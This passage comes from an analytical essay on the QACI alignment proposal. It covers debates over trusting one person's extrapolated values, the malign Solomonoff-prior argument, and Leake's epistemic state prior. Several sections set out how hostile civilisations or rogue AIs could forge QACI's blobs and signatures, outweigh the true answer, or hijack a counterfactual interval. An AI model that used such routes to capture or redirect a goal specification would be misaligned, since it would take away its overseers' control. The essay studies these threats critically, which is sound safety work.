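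The critic wondered whether QACI was just iterated distillation and amplification, in which people work with AI assistants, developers train a new AI to imitate the combination, and the cycle repeats. QACI has also been compared with HCH, an imagined tree of humans who each consult copies of themselves. Leake didn't know distillation and amplification well enough to say, but likes that QACI's set-up involves no AI. Someone could have explained it before the industrial revolution as a way to send messages to your past self. The person inside the intervals can design an amplification scheme if they want one, including something like HCH, and use as many intervals as they need. But developers who train an AI in rounds can examine each round before starting the next, which isn't possible with QACI because its rounds exist only inside a definition.

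Leake also mentioned a possible second version that would drop the marker and locate the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. That would remove the problem of replacing a file's bits, but it would bring back the risk of selecting "a nearby fly or the process of evolution" instead of the human, which is partly why Leake turned to blobs in the dialogue. Leake later judged that another proposal, the epistemic state prior (ESP), had superseded this second version.

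### Morality without a formula

Two commenters on the theory-of-change post doubted that mathematics could capture morality. One said there is no equation for how a robot should save someone from a burning house. The other said they use little mathematics in moral reasoning, which they think relies on fuzzy pattern recognition that no simple formula could replace. This commenter expected a formula that failed for their own decisions to fail for an AI too.

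QACI leaves that reasoning to a person. The person must still return a mathematical scoring function, but this need not revive the objection. The function can call another interval, which amounts to "show me this action and use whatever score I give it". The mathematics then includes the person's judgment without describing it. The harder task is judging the action, which may be the source code of a superintelligent AI.

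### Whether one person is enough

A commenter under *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who was convicted of fraud, and Mao Zedong had the wrong values, or had the right values but too little ability to work out what followed from them. QACI would have to deal with both possibilities.

The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the author said, the only sure solution is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates. The author took comfort that the likely candidates are alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The commenter answered that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster. The author would have been "pretty comfortable" with an AI that maximised Bankman-Fried's extrapolated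 values, but the commenter wasn't comfortable even with an AI that maximised the commenter's own.

The commenter argued that a person's values may depend on their situation, so someone living in a normal society shouldn't necessarily trust a version of themselves with "keys-to-the-universe", just as the idealistic young Mao shouldn't have trusted the later one. The commenter also argued that people can be wrong about what they want. A devout churchgoer might use a superintelligent assistant to protect their faith from doubt, and an overconfident philosopher might skip precautions that matter. The commenter would rather design a social process that most people can justifiably trust, and point the AI at that.

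Leake responds to the worry about power by arguing that, inside the intervals, the person can use the process to design better versions of it, which are more likely to keep or recover the values they had just before launch. Leake accepts that many people would get this wrong, but says that QACI needs only one person or group who wouldn't, and thinks a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, might qualify. That leaves the task of finding "someone smart and reasonable" whose goals are likely to stay stable, which Leake considers much smaller than the original problem.

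Another advantage of QACI is that the person starts each interval afresh, so years of flattery and fear can't change them as they could change Mao, who held power for decades. But the person could still change within minutes, on opening the file and understanding what it gives them. Branching offers little protection, since parallel copies of one person have the same weaknesses and may all fall for the same bad idea. The dialogue also raises the possibility that the person goes mad on realising that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. Leake expects that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them. A rehearsal would be poor evidence of this, because the volunteer would know, or at least could hope, that the world outside was real.

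Leake says that QACI works only for a single person or a small group, but considers this fine if those people want all of humanity to get what it values. They needn't solve morality alone, since they can defer to others or set up a better scheme and defer to that. Leake would give each being the influence it would have had in a fairer history, rather than the influence it seized. Vladimir Putin would get some of what he wants, though less than he could get by ruling Russia ruthlessly, and an AI that wanted paperclips would get some paperclips.

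These replies show that QACI *could* respect everyone's values and could even hand over to the social process the commenter wanted. The person might phone colleagues during the week, or the designers might put a committee in the room. But this all depends on what the person or committee decides, and nobody outside gets a vote. Another commenter told Leake that Orthogonal's methods, if they worked, could be used to hit almost any target, as long as someone could find individuals who wanted to hit it. This commenter therefore didn't accept work on QACI as a substitute for studying which targets are dangerous.

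## Whether hostile or simulated worlds could supply the answer

Random decoys do limited harm because their scores mostly cancel out, but planted decoys all favor the same action. In the invented example of accidental mislocation, the right location has mass 0.3, and the person there scores a good action at 0.9 and a bad one at 0.1. Suppose the other 0.7 belongs to attackers who score the bad action at 1 and the good one at 0. The good action then totals 0.27 and the bad one 0.73. With these scores, the attackers win once they hold about 44% of the mass.

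Leake raises this danger in the dialogue and expects such attacks to come mostly from "unfriendly alien superintelligences" and from AIs built on Earth, including ones that result from QACI. The reason aliens would care about a file on someone's laptop comes from an argument about simplicity priors that is several years older than QACI.

### Why a simplicity prior might be malign

The best-known simplicity prior, the Solomonoff prior, covers every program that prints a string and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this prior is malign, meaning that much of its weight falls on hypotheses containing agents that try to manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, fleshed out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

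1. Some very short programs describe universes where intelligent life evolves. The program states only the laws and the starting conditions, so it needs no extra bits to describe the civilisations that follow.
2. Some of these civilisations care about other universes, and work out that someone elsewhere is using a simplicity prior to make an important decision.
3. They write out, somewhere easy to find in their own universe, the same data that the decision-maker has seen so far.
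4. The hypothesis "run this universe and read the data from that spot" now predicts as well as the true one. At the moment that matters, the civilisation changes the data.

A civilisation can also do this many times over. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, imagines one that runs a trillion simulations of the decision-maker's planet. Together, a trillion hypotheses of equal length carry about as much weight as one that is 40 bits shorter.

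The dispute has continued, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts on it. In one of them, from August 2024, nostalgebraist raised the main doubt, which is about computing power. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program can at best simulate someone who uses an approximation of it. That simulation would have to include the agents' own universe, running far more slowly, and by the time it reached the crucial decision, their chance to influence that decision would have passed. A practical approximation would also favour fast programs over those that simulate whole universes. One commenter replied that the agents needn't simulate everything, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to gain its trust without building a copy of it.

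In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) partly gives up a different doubt. Wyeth had thought that if a sound prior takes the possibility of being in a simulation seriously, then people should too, and nobody is being attacked. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so data from a robot's sensors is surprising. A universe whose inhabitants deliberately target decision-makers would explain that surprise. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The hostile universe must be simple and produce life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing power, care a great deal about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can hardly predict. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

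Under the same post, a commenter pointed out that if Solomonoff induction is limited in program length and running time, its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor by at most a bounded amount. Another replied that a hostile hypothesis can predict correctly until an error would matter. The bound offers little reassurance for QACI, because the AI acts once, on a question about a week that never happened, and no later data can expose a wrong answer.

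Switching to another prior may not help either. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says that the part about Solomonoff induction isn't "particularly load-bearing". QACI's own prior penalises slow universes, but only quadratically. Leake chose that rule so that our universe would keep a reasonable weight, but it also leaves a reasonable weight on universes with hostile civilisations.

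### Planting the blobs

QACI's formula counts every place where simple programs can find the first observation, the question and the second observation in the right order. An attacker would have to put those three strings somewhere and make sure that whatever counts as the answer there gives the desired scores, but would not need to fool a predictor over a long stream of data. The formula also has the blindness that Wyeth describes, since nothing in it requires the strings to be files on a computer. A civilisation that could arrange dust around a star could write them in whatever physical form takes the shortest program to read, which is unlikely to be a laptop's memory.

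A future AI on Earth could copy the strings from a backup. Aliens who have never heard of Earth could generate random strings with a quantum process, and if the many-worlds interpretation is right, every possible string turns up in some branch. For a file of several gigabytes, the branch with the right string has a minuscule weight. But if the designers also used a quantum process to make their file, their own world is a branch with the same weight, so the two penalties cancel. The comparison then depends on which copy comes earlier and is easier to read.

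The observations include things like a dump of Wikipedia, which makes forgery harder, but it is unclear how much harder because Wikipedia's exact text is partly an accident of history. Leake asks for someone with a better grasp of physics to work out whether aliens could forge "any blob or observation" in this way. One idea in the dialogue is to use something like the whole internet as the observation, with the AI looking it up as needed. This might be harder to forge, but the characters think the security problems of connecting the AI to the internet probably rule it out.

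A QACI signature is easier to forge than an ordinary digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. It has no secret, and anyone who understands the scheme knows how to calculate it. Leake and Persson require the hash to be too hard for the AI that pursues the goal to compute, perhaps because it needs a quantum computer and the AI has only a classical one. But the people who sign real answers must be able to compute it, and a rogue AI or an alien civilisation with a quantum computer could too, so the signature mainly keeps out text that nobody meant as an answer.

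### Whether coming first is enough

Leake described the problem before the 2023 formalisation, in the post *QACI*. The AI has to be unable to take over the interval even if it fills nearly all the space it can ever reach with fake intervals that are as easy as possible to find. Leake's solution was to locate the first instance of the AI and ignore every interval after it, but the published formula doesn't do this. Leake and Persson mention also locating the AI's code or its action, but aren't sure that this would prevent the failures they worry about.

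The formula relies instead on favoring the nearest match, a rule that Leake and Persson apply separately to each pair of decoding programs. Suppose one pair reads laptop memory and another reads patterns in dust. The first finds the person's answer after a week. The second finds nothing on the laptop, so its nearest match may be an answer that an AI wrote in dust ten years later, and both answers go into the total.

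If the universe takes about the same number of computing steps each year, an answer after ten years weighs about 270,000 times less than one after a week. But each bit removed from the decoder multiplies the weight by four, so a decoder that is nine bits shorter makes up nearly all of the difference. The shared information about how to find things helps the person here, because the formula already includes a description of laptop memory to find the question, while a dust decoder has to be described from scratch. If the attacker also plants the question in dust, this advantage disappears.

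Time gives even less protection against a complete forgery. The formula measures how long after the beginning of the universe the first observation occurs, so a copy made a million years from now loses only about 0.015% of its weight. The formula then locates the question in that observation's future. If the designers waited a day between the observation and the question, and the attacker waits one second, the attacker's question gets about seven billion times more weight from the shorter gap. Shortening the designers' own gap seems worth doing, but an attacker who controls matter at a small scale could probably shorten theirs further.

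Rescaling the answers adds another risk. If the person never answers, a very late hostile answer has no competition and receives that location's full weight. The designers could fix this by discarding any answer found more than a week or two after the question, if they could define a week without relying on details of physics.

### Threats and majorities

Leake has two further hopes, the Rose bargaining rule and "some good decision theory" that people would work out inside the intervals.

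Rose is a bargaining rule from a LessWrong writer known as Diffractor. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that older rules set each player's payoff by imagining the players split into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A player who can hurt others therefore gets more. Under Rose, a player should gain nothing from having a button that only destroys value, though some conditional threats still work.

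This would help against an attacker with little mass. An attacker with 5% of the mass might return a function that gives a high score to whatever the person fears most, hoping to win concessions in exchange for avoiding it. Rose is meant to make such tactics useless. But the attackers in the opening example actually want the bad action rather than using it as a threat, and they have 70% of the mass. A rule that ignores threats must still give weight to real preferences, and it can't distinguish the attackers' preferences from those of the right people.

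The person does better if the attackers disagree. Suppose ten factions share the 0.7 equally, and each scores only its own favourite action at 1. If the person scores each of these actions at 0.1, each totals 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, well below the good action's 0.27. The factions could instead agree on one action that each of them scores at 0.6, which would total 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45 and win. To do this, they would need to predict one another across universes, which is one of the obstacles on Wyeth's list.

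The person could also make a deal. Against the united attackers, a compromise the person scores at 0.6 and the attackers at 0.9 would total 0.81 and beat the bad action's 0.73. Leake notes that the person's function receives a full description of the universe it is in, and the person has a mathematical oracle, so they could look for planted blobs and for offers the attackers would accept. An attacker who wants a share of the universe's resources might accept a compromise, but one who wants humans to suffer probably wouldn't.

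Leake later considered a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, but thought it would only give hostile hypotheses a different kind of influence. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so every hypothesis would have a veto. This would protect the person from a hostile majority, but it would also let an attacker with a millionth of the mass block every action but one.

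Better decision theory can help with threats, because people who are known never to give in have less reason to fear them. A commenter under Wyeth's post applies this to malign priors in general, arguing that simulators have nothing to gain from targeting someone who would ignore them. Another commenter objects that any decision theory needs a picture of the situation, which comes from the prior. "They're just beliefs about the way the world is", the commenter says of hostile agents in a prior. The objection is even stronger for QACI, where the attackers don't need to persuade anyone. Their scores are added directly to the total, and the person's refusal to cooperate doesn't reduce them.

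### Trouble inside the interval

An attack could also start during the person's own week. The last open problem listed in the dialogue is that someone might launch an unaligned AI during a counterfactual interval, and one of the characters admits they hadn't thought of it. If the AI appeared on the third day, it could sign an answer before the person did, and the preference for early answers would then favour the AI's.

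The designers would have some evidence that the week was safe, since they lived through it and went on to launch their own AI. But the counterfactual week differs from the real one, because the person has received an extraordinary message and can ask for the result of any calculation. If one week in 10,000 went wrong, a chain of 10,000 intervals would have only about a 37% chance of having no failures. Branching helps a lot if failures are independent, since at least two of three parallel intervals would then go wrong only about three times in 100 million. It would help much less if the message itself led people to build the AI, because the failures wouldn't be independent.

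The message would also tell the person that they probably exist only as a hypothesis. Leake answers the worry that this could drive them mad by having the characters learn that they are fictional. One explains that fictional people can't escape, but that they should work out who is imagining them and try to influence that outer world, which is "generally 'realer'". The usual way to do this is to cooperate with whatever the outer world seems to be doing. In QACI, that would mean answering the question as well as possible. Another character then erases everyone's memory of the conversation. The person in QACI also begins each interval with no memory of earlier ones, so they would have to absorb the news again each time, though a note from an earlier interval could prepare them.

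The advice is sensible if the outer world is friendly, and Leake's character guesses that its authors are "like us". But the person can't be sure the message comes from QACI's designers. Aliens might simulate the same week to learn how the person would answer, or to frighten them into answering differently, and then cooperating would be a mistake. The hostile civilisations in Christiano's argument follow the same advice, since they too live inside someone else's hypothesis and try to steer the world outside it.

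### Replacing programs with beliefs

In 2024 Leake called malignancy in the prior "a strong crux" of designing a goal for AI. An AI has to draw its hypotheses from some prior, whether it is modelling the universe it is in, the source of a blog it is meant to continue, or the person it is talking to. The usual sources are the Solomonoff prior, versions that penalise slow programs, and the preferences built into neural networks. Leake worries that hostile hypotheses could dominate any of them.

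Leake's alternative, the epistemic state prior (ESP), is a prior over what a user believes. Leake presents it as part of a chatbot design that assumes an inner-aligned oracle for mathematical problems. Each second, the chatbot outputs its estimate of what the user, as they were at the start, would add to the conversation after a long reflection like QACI's. The model of the user has to fit the conversation and "cooperate back", which means that the modelled user, if given power, would hand that power to the real user, but the model needn't be exact.

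The user helps by stating beliefs with probabilities attached. Suppose they say:

- If *a* is smaller than *b* and *b* is smaller than *c*, then *a* is smaller than *c*: 0.99.
- The moon is smaller than the earth: 0.95.
- The earth is smaller than the sun: 0.95.

The AI can infer that the user also thinks the moon is smaller than the sun. A perfectly consistent person would have to give this a probability of at least 0.89, because the three doubts add up to 0.11. Leake wants the model to be fairly consistent but not perfectly so, since a perfectly consistent person would be certain of every mathematical truth. For the same reason, the ESP assigns probabilities to written expressions rather than to the facts they express. "2+2=4" and a famous conjecture may both be necessarily true, but people don't believe them equally.

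Other rules fill in what the user hasn't said. By default, a belief is uncertain and changes slowly, and the user's beliefs together contain roughly an expected number of bits. This last rule limits the size of a hypothesis without requiring the shortest program. In a prior over programs, an impostor can behave like the user until it strikes. Leake hopes that the ESP makes this harder, because an impostor's beliefs should be stranger and more complex than a sincere person's.

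That seems plausible for beliefs, but the chatbot still has to predict what the user would do. Leake's sketch therefore brings back programs, weighting each by how strongly the user would believe that it describes them. Hardly anyone has an opinion about a particular program millions of bits long, so an impostor that has matched the whole conversation so far might get about as much weight as an accurate model, unless something the user said rules out its later behaviour. Adding rules of inference, with simpler rules weighted more heavily, could make the modelled beliefs more consistent, but Leake asks whether this is just a prior over programs "with extra steps". Leake calls the mathematics mostly "pseudomath" and is unsure how several of these default rules should combine when they conflict.

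A commenter asked what happens if the user is fundamentally wrong in a way that isn't obvious, or makes statements with little connection to what the AI needs to know. A mistake about the moon would do little harm, because the ESP is meant to describe the user's beliefs, true or not. Users' mistakes about themselves are more serious. One of Leake's examples is a user who says they would repeat something word for word if asked to during the reflection. If they would actually paraphrase it, the accurate model of them gets less weight than one that would repeat it exactly. Accuracy would matter most for how users would handle temptation or power, and people are often wrong about this.

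The same commenter disputed Leake's reasons for rejecting another approach, in which the AI doesn't assign probabilities to all its hypotheses and picks the action with the best worst case. Leake feared that such an AI would always choose to do nothing, because some hypothesis would rule out everything else. The commenter said that uncertainty without probabilities, called "Knightian" uncertainty, reflects the limits on which hypotheses anyone can write down, not the presence of an adversary. Leake replied that the reason makes no difference, since "for any reasonable action, there's probly a knightian hypothesis which blacklists it". Leake is right that the reason for the uncertainty doesn't change the calculation. But if doing nothing lets someone else's AI kill everyone, as Leake expects, then some hypothesis rules out doing nothing as well, and the AI would have no reason to prefer doing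 nothing or any other action.
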